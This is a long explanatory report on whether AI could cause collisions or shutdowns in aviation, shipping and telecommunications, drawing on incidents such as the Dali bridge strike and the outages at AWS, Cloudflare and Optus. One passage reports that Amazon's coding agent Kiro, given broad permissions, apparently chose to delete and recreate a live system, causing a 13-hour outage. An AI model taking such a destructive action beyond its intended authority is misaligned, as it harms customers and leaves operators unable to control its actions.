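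On 16 September, NATS reported that the cause was a previously unknown defect in old software. When a routine request for an aircraft identification code coincided with a higher-priority message, the flight data became corrupted. Harding (2026), in *NATS report reveals one-millisecond software defect behind September air traffic chaos*, reports that the software was vulnerable for only about a millisecond. This kind of fault, called a race condition, is very hard to find by testing because a test has to get the timing exactly right.

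NATS found no evidence of an attack. It was investigating itself while Ryanair demanded Rolfe's resignation, but it had little reason to invent a defect in its own software. NATS calls the software "legacy", which suggests that the defect is older than AI coding tools. The chance that AI caused this failure is perhaps one in 100. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority has ordered an independent review, with a final report due by 8 March 2027, according to CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*. If the review finds that a recent change introduced the defect, there would be good reason to look at AI again.

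### When the backup fails too

In its editorial, the Citizen also asked why such an important system had no emergency backup. NATS did have fallback procedures, which kept aircraft safe but allowed much less traffic. An earlier British failure shows that a second computer would not necessarily have kept the flights moving.

At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a NATS system that converts flight plans into a form controllers' computers can use received a valid plan for a transatlantic flight. The route included two navigation points that were thousands of miles apart but had the same name. The software could not identify which part of the route crossed the UK, so it shut down its automatic processing to avoid sending controllers wrong information. The backup then tried to process the same plan and shut down too, according to Airport Technology's *Report reveals cause of UK’s air traffic control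 outage*.

This was a common-cause failure, in which the same software failed twice on the same input. Engineers needed six hours to restore automatic processing, partly because the error log didn't identify the flight plan responsible. NATS reported that about 75% of planned flights still operated that day, but disruption to passengers lasted for the rest of the week.

Until then, the system had processed more than 15 million flight plans in almost five years without causing a delay. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a failure rate of up to one in 5 million plans, or about one failure every 20 months.

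Physical backups can also share a weakness with the primary systems. The halt to Dallas flights in September 2025 began when two fibre-optic cables were cut. American Airlines' chief operating officer, quoted by CBS News, said the cuts affected both the primary and backup paths for radar, radio and computer data. American alone cancelled more than 530 flights that Friday.

Another cable cut shows how easily AI could get the blame. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that on 21 September 2026, the day SMART launched, an Amtrak construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast. Without the damaged cable as evidence, the timing would have looked even more suspicious than that of the US ground stop on 13 November.

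### The aircraft already in the air

Stopping departures keeps grounded aircraft safe and steadily reduces how many planes controllers must manage as flights land. That is why shutdowns have stranded hundreds of thousands of people without causing a crash.

Aircraft already in the air need somewhere to land before their fuel runs low. On domestic flights, US rules require airliners to carry enough fuel to reach their destination, continue to an alternate airport if the weather makes one necessary, and then fly for another 45 minutes. But a long halt to departures fills the airports. In September 2026, NATS had to divert some flights bound for Britain because so many aircraft were arriving and so few were leaving.

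The Dallas failure was smaller than either British one but more dangerous in this respect, because it affected both radar and radio. "I know the whole metropolitan area is out of radar," a controller said in a radio recording quoted by CBS News' *North Texas communications outage disrupts flights last week*. Controllers can manage without radar by asking pilots for their positions and leaving larger gaps between aircraft. If the radio fails too, pilots follow standard lost-communication procedures, neighbouring centres try to reach them, and onboard systems continue to detect nearby traffic. That should work for a short time, but a storm or an emergency on board would make it much riskier.

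The worst fault would be one that left the system running. Both British systems disconnected themselves when they detected a serious error. If software kept supplying plausible but wrong altitudes, nobody would have a reason to halt departures, and the fault could cause a collision instead of a shutdown. Machine-learning software needs particular care because its wrong answers often look much like its right ones.

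### How plausible are the two scenarios?

| Question | Collision | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| What authority does the AI have? | None over aircraft; SMART advises planners | None known over the core systems, though AI may help write their software |
| How long is there to intervene? | Minutes for a controller, about half a minute for the onboard system | Hours for aircraft on the ground, less for those in the air |
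| Is the backup independent? | The onboard system mostly is, apart from the transponders | Often not, as in Britain in 2023 and in Dallas |
| Is there a safe state? | Only after landing | Yes, for aircraft that have not left |
| Can the fault strike everywhere at once? | Bad data could spread widely, but each collision needs two aircraft in the same place | Yes, one system can serve a whole country |

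The chance that AI guidance causes a collision involving an airliner in 2027 is probably below one in 10,000, and most of that risk comes from cases where a controller is overloaded. The risk would be much higher if an AI system could send instructions to pilots without a controller's approval.

An ordinary fault will very probably stop or sharply restrict flights across a whole country again in 2027. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that investigators find AI helped to cause such a shutdown, most likely because it wrote some of the software. SMART could not easily cause one today, since controllers can work without it. That may change, because the FAA plans to replace its old traffic flow system with FMDS, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. Once the old system is gone, a fault in FMDS could slow traffic across the US. The FAA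 should practise running a busy day without FMDS before it switches the old system off.

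## Ships: could AI cause a collision, a grounding or a blocked port?

Ships move much more slowly than aircraft, so a crew usually has minutes instead of seconds to correct a bad command. But a large ship turns and stops slowly, and in a harbour a few minutes may not be enough. AI could cause a disaster if a navigation system misread another vessel or its own position and steered into danger. A ship without a crew could also break down where nobody can reach it in time, or one faulty update could disable a whole fleet.

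A tug towing a barge at night is the easiest example to imagine of AI misreading another vessel. The towline can be several hundred metres long, with much of it underwater. Tugs show extra lights to warn other ships, but software trained on too few examples of these lights might take the tug and the barge for two unrelated vessels and steer between them. That would cause an accident only if the software controlled the rudder, the officer on watch didn't notice, and nobody answered the tug's radio warnings.

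### Which ships let software steer

Most AI at sea still only points out other vessels to the officer on watch or suggests a route, but a few systems can steer the ship. In 2022 the Prism Courage, a large gas carrier, sailed about 20,000 kilometres from Texas to South Korea. Software from Avikus, part of the South Korean HD Hyundai group, steered for about half of that distance while the crew supervised. Avikus has since sold the system to other shipowners. Also in 2022, a small Japanese container ship called the Suzaku made a round trip of about 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay, almost all of it under automatic control with a crew on board.

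The Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship, has carried fertiliser along the Norwegian coast since 2022. It started with people on the bridge, and its owner planned to remove the crew in stages.

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship, a 15-metre research vessel, crossed the Atlantic in 2022 with nobody on board. Its worst problems were equipment failures. A broken exhaust part ended its first attempt in 2021, and electrical faults in 2022 forced it to stop in the Azores and later divert to Canada. An engineer on board might have fixed some of these faults at sea.

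Crewless and remotely operated ships are still few, but a growing number are completing tests successfully, according to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, as reported in PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026). The tests show that the technology works but are weak evidence that it is safe, because ordinary ships also finish almost every voyage without a collision.

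### Why good seamanship is hard to program

Ships everywhere follow the same traffic rules, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972. Some are easy to turn into software. When two motor vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). When their paths cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other keeps its course and speed.

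The timing is harder. Two ships on crossing courses at right angles, each making 15 knots and six nautical miles apart, could collide in about 17 minutes if neither turns. The ship that must give way has to act early and substantially, but the rules don't specify whether "early" means with 12 minutes left or with six. The other ship must hold its course at first. It may turn once the first ship is clearly not giving way, and it must turn when the first ship can no longer avoid the collision alone. An officer judges these moments from the size of the ships, the weather and the other vessel's behaviour, but a programmer has to choose numbers, and a number that suits a ferry could make a loaded tanker turn much too late.

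The basic rules describe meetings between two vessels, but in a crowded strait a ship may have to give way to one vessel while holding its course for another. The regulations rely on good seamanship in such cases, and they allow a captain to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

Software trained on millions of simulated encounters could learn some of this judgement, and it would never fall asleep on watch, as officers sometimes do. But the situations that most need seamanship are rare, so there are few real examples to train or test it on. Programs from different manufacturers might also wrongly predict each other's moves, leaving each ship waiting for the other to turn.

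### Backups, pilots and tugs

A ship has other protection if the officer on watch and the regulations both fail. International rules require a second means of moving the rudder and an emergency source of electricity. On most large ships, an alarm also sounds if the officer shows no sign of activity for several minutes.

In harbours, a pilot with local knowledge directs the ship, and tugs can hold or push it if its engine fails. Staff at a vessel traffic service follow ships by radar and radio and warn them of danger. Classification societies, private organisations that set technical rules for hulls and machinery, inspect ships to check that they comply.

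Most of these safeguards should work as well against an AI's mistake as against a person's. A pilot who sees the ship turning the wrong way can order the rudder turned the other way, whether a person or an AI was steering. But the order is useless if the rudder has no power, and a tug can help only if it is close by.

### Why stopping may not make a ship safe

A ship with a serious fault can in principle stop and wait, but it needs a long distance to stop. IMO's standards allow a ship up to 15 times its length to stop from nearly full speed with the engine in full reverse, and up to 20 times for some very large ships. For a 300-metre ship, 15 lengths is 4.5 kilometres. Without an engine, it would coast even farther and then drift with the wind and current.

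A drifting ship may be safe for days in mid-ocean but for less than five minutes in a harbour channel. In New Orleans, the tanker hit the cruise ship two minutes after the tanker's steering failed. An anchor helps if the water is shallow enough, but it needs time to take hold.

### How a loose wire brought down a bridge

The 300-metre container ship Dali left its berth in Baltimore shortly after midnight on 26 March 2024 with two pilots on board. Two tugs helped it into the main channel and then left, as was usual there. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), a label on a signal wire covered too much of its tip and kept the wire from going fully into its socket. When the wire lost contact, a circuit breaker opened and cut power to much of the ship's equipment.

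| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 min 9 s | The power fails and all three steering pumps stop, about 975 metres from the bridge |
| 4 min 1 s | The main engine shuts down |
| 3 min 11 s | An electrician restores power by hand, and the senior pilot asks for the bridge to close |
| 2 min 59 s | The emergency generator starts supplying power |
| 2 min 7 s | The pilot orders the crew to drop an anchor, and the power fails again two seconds later |
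| 1 min 33 s | The electrician restores the remaining power |
| 1 min 14 s | A crew member reports that he cannot release the anchor brake |
| 48 s | Police block traffic onto the bridge |
| 27 s | The crew member confirms that he has released the anchor |
| 0 s | The Dali hits a bridge pier at 6.4 knots |

The Dali had backup equipment, but much of it depended on the same power supply, and all three steering pumps lost power together. The main engine shut down because its cooling pump had stopped, a design that met the classification rules when the ship was built. Such a shutdown protects the engine from overheating, but it endangered the ship because a rudder works poorly without a propeller driving water past it. The emergency generator took 70 seconds to supply power, longer than the 45 seconds international rules allow.

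The power failed a second time because the crew had been supplying fuel to two generators with a pump meant for flushing the fuel pipes. Unlike the proper fuel pumps, it didn't restart by itself after the first failure.

The ship slowed only from 8.9 to 6.4 knots in those four minutes, which left it with about half its kinetic energy. The NTSB estimated that it hit the pier with more than four times the force the pier could withstand. Police had stopped the traffic in time, but nobody warned the seven road workers on the bridge, and six of them died. The wreckage blocked the port's main channel, which fully reopened on 10 June, almost 11 weeks later.

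Within hours of the crash, the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones and the influencer Andrew Tate were blaming a cyberattack. Video shows the ship's lights going out before it turns towards the pier, and Tate took the turn for deliberate steering. But the timeline shows that when the helmsman reported the ship swinging to starboard, he had the wheel hard over to port and the steering pumps had no power, so nobody could have been steering it into the pier with the rudder.

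AI had no part in the accident and probably would not have prevented it. Simpler automation could have helped. If the crew had set the breakers to automatic, the first power failure would have lasted 10 seconds instead of 58, but the NTSB did not conclude that this would have prevented the crash.

Without a crew, the Dali might have been in even more trouble. The electrician closed the breakers by hand, an engineer went down several decks to restart the fuel pump, and a third man freed the anchor brake. A ship designed to sail without people would need machinery that can do all this. But the crew had also made the Dali more fragile by using the wrong pump and leaving the breakers on manual.

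### The crew that didn't know the autopilot was on

The Dali's crew knew that the power had failed, whereas the crew of HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy ship, wrongly thought that something had failed.

The New Zealand navy ship was surveying a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024. When it was due to turn, it was about half a nautical mile from the reef and moving at 6 knots (Crisp, 2025, *Final sinking report finds additional causes*), which gave the crew about five minutes to act. They tried to turn with the thruster controls, but the ship didn't respond because it was still on autopilot (Schuler, 2025, *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion*). They believed something else had gone wrong and didn't check whether the ship was under manual control (ABC News, *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship*).

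The Manawanui hit the reef at 11 knots and travelled another 365 metres, grounding several times. Newstalk ZB's *Final report into why HMNZS Manawanui hit Samoan reef and sunk* reports that the crew regained full control after 10 minutes by switching off the autopilot. The ship sank the next day, but all 75 people on board survived.

The autopilot was ordinary automation and did what the crew had set it to do. NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking* (2025) reports that the official inquiry blamed a series of human errors and found 12 further contributing factors. Blaming the crew is fair, but there was also a design problem, because when a ship doesn't respond to its controls, the reason should be obvious.

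AI could make this problem worse. An autopilot that holds a steady heading is fairly easy to recognise, but when software changes course by itself, the change could look like the result of a person steering, a current or a fault. An officer who has to work out the cause has less time to turn.

### What IMO's code asks of autonomous ships

IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July, but it is voluntary. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a working group was due to start planning in December 2026 how to collect experience with the code. Work on a mandatory version should continue in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's road map allows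 for a later start if the mandatory code is not mature enough.

The full text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Its main provisions on remote control and fallback are these:

- One human master is responsible for the ship at all times. The master may work from a control centre on shore, but has to be on board if anybody else is.
- Operators need a simple override that is independent of the navigation system and works immediately.
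- The connection between ship and shore has to keep its full capacity after any single failure. If it still becomes too weak, the ship may have to enter a "fallback state", IMO's term for a safe state that the designers planned in advance.
- Only one place can control the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and on shore have to show which.
- If hackers get into the control centre, a separate mechanism has to cut it off from the ship.

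Some of this would have helped in the two accidents. A display that clearly showed what had control might have saved the Manawanui. An autonomous ship's anchor must also work remotely or automatically in an emergency, so nobody would need to free a brake by hand.

The provisions on fallback states are weaker because they set sensible goals without specifying how to meet them. A fallback state should avoid harm to people, other ships and structures, and a ship may need more than one available at any time. But it is hard to think of a fallback state that would have stopped the Dali within 975 metres without an engine. A crewless ship in that channel would probably need a tug alongside or a second, independent way to keep moving and steering. The NTSB has asked the US Coast Guard to study the second option for large cargo ships with one engine.

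The code also contains little specific to software that learns. Under the code, people should be able to explain the software's decisions, which is difficult with a large neural network. Its goal is the safety "expected of a conventional ship", and it has no numerical target like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This gives national authorities a lot of freedom to decide how much testing is enough.

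IMO did consider shared faults. It says an autonomous ship should have a new survey after a major software update that could affect compatibility, security or stability, and that designers have to consider events that could disrupt several systems at once. In an invented example, if 500 ships installed the same faulty steering update and 5% of them were in narrow waters when it failed, 25 ships would be in immediate danger, possibly with too few tugs to help them. Crews could switch to steering by hand, but a crewless fleet would depend on control centres, which might be running the same faulty software. Trying the update on a few ships first would reduce this risk at little cost.

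### Ships that think they are somewhere else

Satellite navigation is already giving ships false positions on a large scale. This is the clearest case of bad data that would mislead people and AI alike. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* describes two forms of interference. Jamming drowns out the weak satellite signals with noise, and spoofing replaces them with fakes. Attackers often combine the two, according to Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026). Jamming makes a receiver lose the real satellites, and when the receiver searches for new signals, it locks on to the louder fakes.

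In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia was sailing through the Red Sea when its displays showed it hundreds of miles farther south and moving in a new direction. The crew became disoriented and the ship ran aground. The salvage took more than five weeks.

Faragher counts two groundings and one collision from interference in 2025 that together cost nearly $100 million. The collision was probably the one between the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn near the Strait of Hormuz that June. The United Arab Emirates blamed it on a navigational misjudgement, so it is less certain that interference caused it.

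The problem grew when the US and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region on 28 February alone. Lloyd's List Intelligence separately counted 1,735 incidents affecting 655 vessels by 3 March, typically lasting three to four hours. Armies use the interference mainly to confuse drones and missiles, so the ships were not the targets.

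Ships also lose GPS far from any war. On the night of 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported that they had lost it. Local harbour officials quoted in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) said the likely cause was a GPS test. The weather was clear and every ship reached port safely. Goward leads a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but the ships' position reports support the basic facts.

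A false satellite position can defeat several safeguards at once, because a ship's electronic chart uses it and so does the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's position to other vessels and to traffic services. Zak Kassas, an engineer quoted in The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, warns that spoofed signals can look normal to crews and automated systems. Software that steered by satellite position and AIS could therefore get the positions of its own ship and others wrong without detecting the error.

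Crude spoofing is easy to detect. In the California incident, one container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots, which a single fixed rule could reject as impossible. A slow drift is more dangerous because it causes no sudden jump on the screen. If the false position moved away from the true one at half a knot, the error would reach one nautical mile after two hours.

The best protection is to compare the satellite position with an independent reference, such as the radar outline of the coast, the depth of the water or a lighthouse. Officers know how to do this but may not do it often enough. AI could make the same comparison every second, so a well-designed system might detect a slow drift sooner than a busy crew. An AI system without sensors for these checks would be as vulnerable to false signals as the satellite receiver.

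### The five questions at sea

| Question | Ship with a crew | Ship without a crew |
|---|---|---|
| What authority does the AI have? | Mostly advice, though it steers a few ships under supervision | It may control course and speed, with an override on shore |
| How long is there to intervene? | Often 10 minutes or more in open water, perhaps two to five in a harbour | The same, but a remote operator may need longer to understand the problem |
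| Is the backup independent? | Partly; steering pumps can share a power supply, and displays can share a false position | Partly, and remote help also depends on the connection to shore |
| Is there a safe state? | Usually in open water, rarely in a narrow channel | The same, but nobody is there to make repairs |
| Can the fault strike everywhere at once? | Yes, through an update or regional interference | Yes, and a control centre can add another shared fault |

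In 2027, learned software probably has a less than one in 1,000 chance of steering a ship into an accident that kills ten or more people, mainly because so few ships let it steer. It is probably about as unlikely to block a major port for a week or longer. A minor collision or grounding is more likely, perhaps one in ten, because more companies are running trials. These estimates should rise if large ships start entering busy harbours without a crew before the mandatory code takes effect.

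False satellite positions are a much more immediate danger. If accidents continued at the rate Faragher counted in 2025, the chance of at least one more grounding or collision in 2027 would be about 95%. If a ship involved has AI on board, investigators should find out whether the AI was steering and whether it could check the ship's position independently.

Ports could reduce the risk of another bridge collapse like the one in Baltimore by requiring an escort tug to stay with each large ship, at a speed that lets the tug help, until the ship has passed any bridge it could bring down. They don't need to wait for better AI or for the IMO's mandatory code to do this.

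## Communications: could AI cut off phones, the internet or emergency calls?

A phone company can change the settings on thousands of machines remotely, and it often lets software decide when. Suppose a machine-learning system saves power at night by shutting down some of the company's gateways, which pass calls from one part of the network to another. One night, within five minutes, it shuts down gateways across the country that emergency calls depend on. The network reroutes ordinary calls, so the engineers' screens look normal. Emergency calls fail until somebody notices, works out why and reverses the change.

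Nobody has publicly traced an outage like this to AI. But conventional software and human mistakes have already caused every part of it, and software has more freedom to act in communications than in aviation or shipping.

Software has that freedom because engineers could not keep up if they had to approve every change. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, keeps hundreds of thousands of address records for a single database service in each of its regions, and software updates them as machines fail and new ones arrive. The drawback is that a wrong network setting takes effect as soon as it arrives, whereas a ship needs minutes to turn after a wrong command. Most of this software follows fixed rules, but a machine-learning system that replaced it would probably get the same authority.

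### A timing fault at Amazon Web Services

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, one of AWS's main databases became unreachable in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to the software that maintains the database's entry in DNS, the internet's address book.

One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan for which machines should receive traffic. Another program, the Enactor, puts the plans into effect and runs as three copies in case one fails. That night one copy was running unusually slowly. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it acted, a faster copy installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one, which the faster copy then deleted while clearing away old plans. This left the database's entry with no addresses.

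This was a race condition, like the defect that disrupted British air traffic control in 2026. The three copies were supposed to protect the service, but an interaction between two of them caused the fault.

The automation could not repair the empty entry. Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes, but they also had to repair some of their own tools and did not restore the addresses until 2:25 a.m. Once the addresses were back, the system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts expired before they finished, and AWS had no established procedure for that. Later, automatic health checks removed working machines from service because their network settings had not arrived yet. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

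AWS's customer support system moved to another region as planned, but a program that supplies account information sent it invalid answers, which locked out legitimate customers. The designers had prepared for that program to fail, but not for it to keep running and give wrong answers, a problem that is especially relevant to AI.

The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The messaging service Signal was down for some of that time, heise online's *AWS Outage* reports, and people phoning companies that use Amazon's call-centre software got busy tones or silence.

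AWS's report doesn't mention AI, although people on social media blamed AI for the failure. The sequence of events in the report requires only two programs that follow fixed rules and happen to act in an unlucky order. The report doesn't say who or what wrote the defective code, but there is no particular reason to suspect AI.

AWS turned off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them. It also decided to limit how much capacity its health checks can remove when they shift traffic away from a failing site. A limit like that would work just as well on a learned system, even if nobody understood why the system was trying to remove capacity.

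### The filter that broke the software around it

A machine-learning model was much more closely involved in the failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. The model estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot, using about 60 traits of the request, called features. Cloudflare sends a file listing these features to its whole network every few minutes, because bots change their tactics quickly.

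On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare added duplicate entries to a file of features (Cloudflare, 2025). The program that read the file had room for 200 features. When the list grew past that limit, the program crashed instead of rejecting the file, and websites that depended on the program showed error pages.

Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore turned away real people. It must have looked to those visitors as though an AI had mistaken them for bots, but the scoring had broken down and the model hadn't misclassified anyone.

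An automated test detected the trouble three minutes after the first errors, but engineers took three hours to get most traffic flowing again. Cloudflare had been updating its database gradually, and each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also happened to go down.

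This outage could count as AI-related, because the file existed only to supply a machine-learning model. But it is weak evidence about the dangers of learned software, since an oversized list of blocked addresses could have crashed a similar program. It does show that adding a model to a network also adds data files, updates and limits that can fail even when the model works.

### What AI coding agents did at Amazon

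In December 2025 an AI agent apparently took down an AWS service for 13 hours, the Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

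Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected only a tool that customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had asked about it. It also told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

These accounts are compatible. The newspaper describes a harmful output, Amazon describes an agent with too much authority and a missing safeguard, and a failure like this needs all three. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to delete the system, so it is misleading to say that AI wasn't a cause, even though Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted it by hand. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which is sensible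 either way.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Without a public record of the incident, outsiders can't tell whether it affected AWS.

The next dispute was about a nearly six-hour outage of Amazon's online shop in March 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune (2026), the newspaper later reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the engineering meeting. The deletion could have been an attempt to hide embarrassing information or an ordinary correction to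 a draft.

Amazon said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. It said AI-written code played no part in any of them and AWS was not involved. The company also denied that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, though the newspaper had found that requirement in the briefing note.

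Amazon's admission about the wiki is probably the most reliable evidence, because Amazon sells AI tools and had no reason to invent it. A person acted on advice from AI, yet Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI". The old wiki page might have misled a human reader too, but a careful one could have noticed its date, which an AI tool's summary may leave out.

The claims grew as the story spread. A summary in the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) says that poorly reviewed AI-generated code took down both Amazon's shop and AWS services. Amazon denies both parts of this account. The summary is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD warns that it does not represent its official views, but somebody counting incidents could easily miss the label and the warning.

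Meanwhile, agents are doing more of the work. In November 2026 Amazon released AWS Emulator, which imitates AWS on a programmer's own computer. Thousands of agents wrote every line of it, according to *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026). A bug in the emulator should mostly affect the programmer running it, so it is reasonable to let agents work on it with little supervision. Doing the same on a live network would be much riskier, and the public might not hear about the mistakes. AWS promises public reports only after outages with broad and significant impact, so the Kiro incident became known because employees talked to a journalist.

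### The outage that cost lives

The deadliest of these failures was at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company. Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers at its contractor Nokia locked a gateway in South Australia to prepare for a firewall upgrade, without first redirecting the traffic. Ordinary calls soon reconnected through other gateways, but many calls to 000, Australia's emergency number, did not.

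During the Optus outage, customers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales made 605 emergency calls over about 14 hours, and 455 never connected. Optus now links the outage to two deaths, and coroners are still investigating, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. Information Age reports that the first count was four, and a senior official, Chisholm, gave an earlier count of three in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. A link means that someone died after a call failed, and the coroners have to determine whether an ambulance would have saved them.

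Kerry Schott, who reviewed the outage for Optus, found at least ten mistakes, which TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* describes in detail. Six earlier upgrades of the same kind had not involved locking a gateway, but an Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution". Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that did not automatically include redirecting the traffic, and three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia also classified the work as having "no impact", which let it avoid a closer engineering review.

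Alerts began within minutes, but Nokia's engineers assumed the planned work had set them off. Between 10:13 a.m. and 2:11 p.m., five customers told Optus they couldn't reach 000, but call-centre staff following a script did not pass the reports on. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 p.m., and emergency calls were working again within minutes.

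Schott blamed a lack of care and discipline. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a reliability engineer's post on the blog Surfing Complexity, objects that the engineer who locked the gateway followed the approved procedure exactly, and that the review never explains why Nokia chose that procedure. The objection is a good one, because carelessness is a weak explanation when three reviewers miss the same step. Software following the 2022 procedure would also have locked the gateway, but a company that blames carelessness might think that replacing the people with software would solve the problem.

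None of the published findings mentions AI, but a machine-learning system could easily make the same mistake. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in individual states. A system that had learned to keep that total high might have detected no harm in locking the gateway.

### The safeguards, and how they failed

With **staged release**, a company tries a change on a small part of its network before extending it to the rest. If a bad setting goes to 1% of 10 million phones first, it affects 100,000 phones instead of all of them. Cloudflare was changing its database in stages, but the file the database produced went to its whole network at once.

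Staged release works less well for emergency calls because they are rare. The affected parts of Optus's network had about 43 an hour. A trial on 1% of that traffic would have included roughly one call every two hours, so engineers could have watched for an hour and noticed nothing. Automatic test calls in every region after each change would be much more useful.

**Automatic rollback** restores the previous settings when errors increase. It needs a measurement that detects the harm and a way to tell which change to reverse. Optus didn't have a good enough measurement. Cloudflare detected the harm within three minutes, but its engineers were still looking for the change responsible more than an hour and a half later.

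A **separate management network** lets engineers reach their equipment when the main network is down. In July 2022 a configuration change brought down the core network of the Canadian operator Rogers, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Rogers engineers also lost remote access because it depended on the same core.

With **emergency roaming**, a phone that can't place an emergency call on its own network is supposed to use any other network it can find. At Optus, this worked for only 66 of the 605 calls. Another 84 got through by a different path within Optus. Optus had shortened its phones' emergency timer to 10 seconds to help certain Google phones retry failed emergency calls. Other Australian operators use 150 to 600 seconds, and Schott's review suggests that the short setting made it harder for phones to switch networks. Some phones also spent time searching for 3G networks that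 had closed in 2024.

Roaming to other networks had already failed during Optus's outage in November 2023. About 2,700 emergency calls did not get through, according to *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability* (Davis, 2024). A partly working network can be more dangerous than a dead one, because a phone that still detects its own network may not look for another.

**Outage reporting** should let the authorities warn the public and check on people whose calls failed. Optus told the government about its triple-zero outage at 2:45 p.m., and seven minutes later said it was over and had affected up to 10 calls. Optus also sent a notice to the wrong email address, according to SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*.

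**Rules on emergency calls** give operators a reason to maintain the other safeguards. Australia's regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches. Each carries a maximum penalty of 250,000 Australian dollars, so the total could reach about 251 million. But penalties did not prevent a further outage after Optus companies paid more than 12 million dollars over the one in 2023.

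| | AWS, October 2025 | Cloudflare | Kiro | Optus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part | None known | File was for a model, which made no error | Agent reportedly deleted a live system | None known |
| Staged release | Most damage stayed in one region | Bypassed by the file | Not reported; no second approval needed | 15 firewalls went well, the next used a different procedure |
| Rollback | Automation couldn't repair the entry | Done by hand after three hours | Service down for 13 hours | Nothing triggered it |
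| Management access | Some internal tools failed | Many customers couldn't log in to their controls | Not reported | Worked |
| Emergency roaming | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Mostly failed |
| Reporting | Public report within days | Public report the same day | Public learned from a newspaper | Late and far too low |

In September 2026 the Senate inquiry recommended compulsory roaming for ordinary calls and texts as well. Government senators doubted that this was the best way to improve access to 000, and the opposition wanted to wait for a competition inquiry. Telstra, the country's largest phone company, now answers 000 calls, and the committee also wanted a public body to take over that job. That might improve accountability, but it wouldn't have helped the 455 callers, because their calls failed before they reached Telstra's operators.

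### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as "high-risk" when it is used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Digital infrastructure includes phone networks, cloud services and DNS providers. High-risk systems are allowed, but their makers must manage the risks, test the systems' accuracy, document how they work, make them keep logs and enable people to oversee and stop them. The logs would particularly help investigators find out whether AI made a change.

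These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026; Lewis Silkin, 2026).

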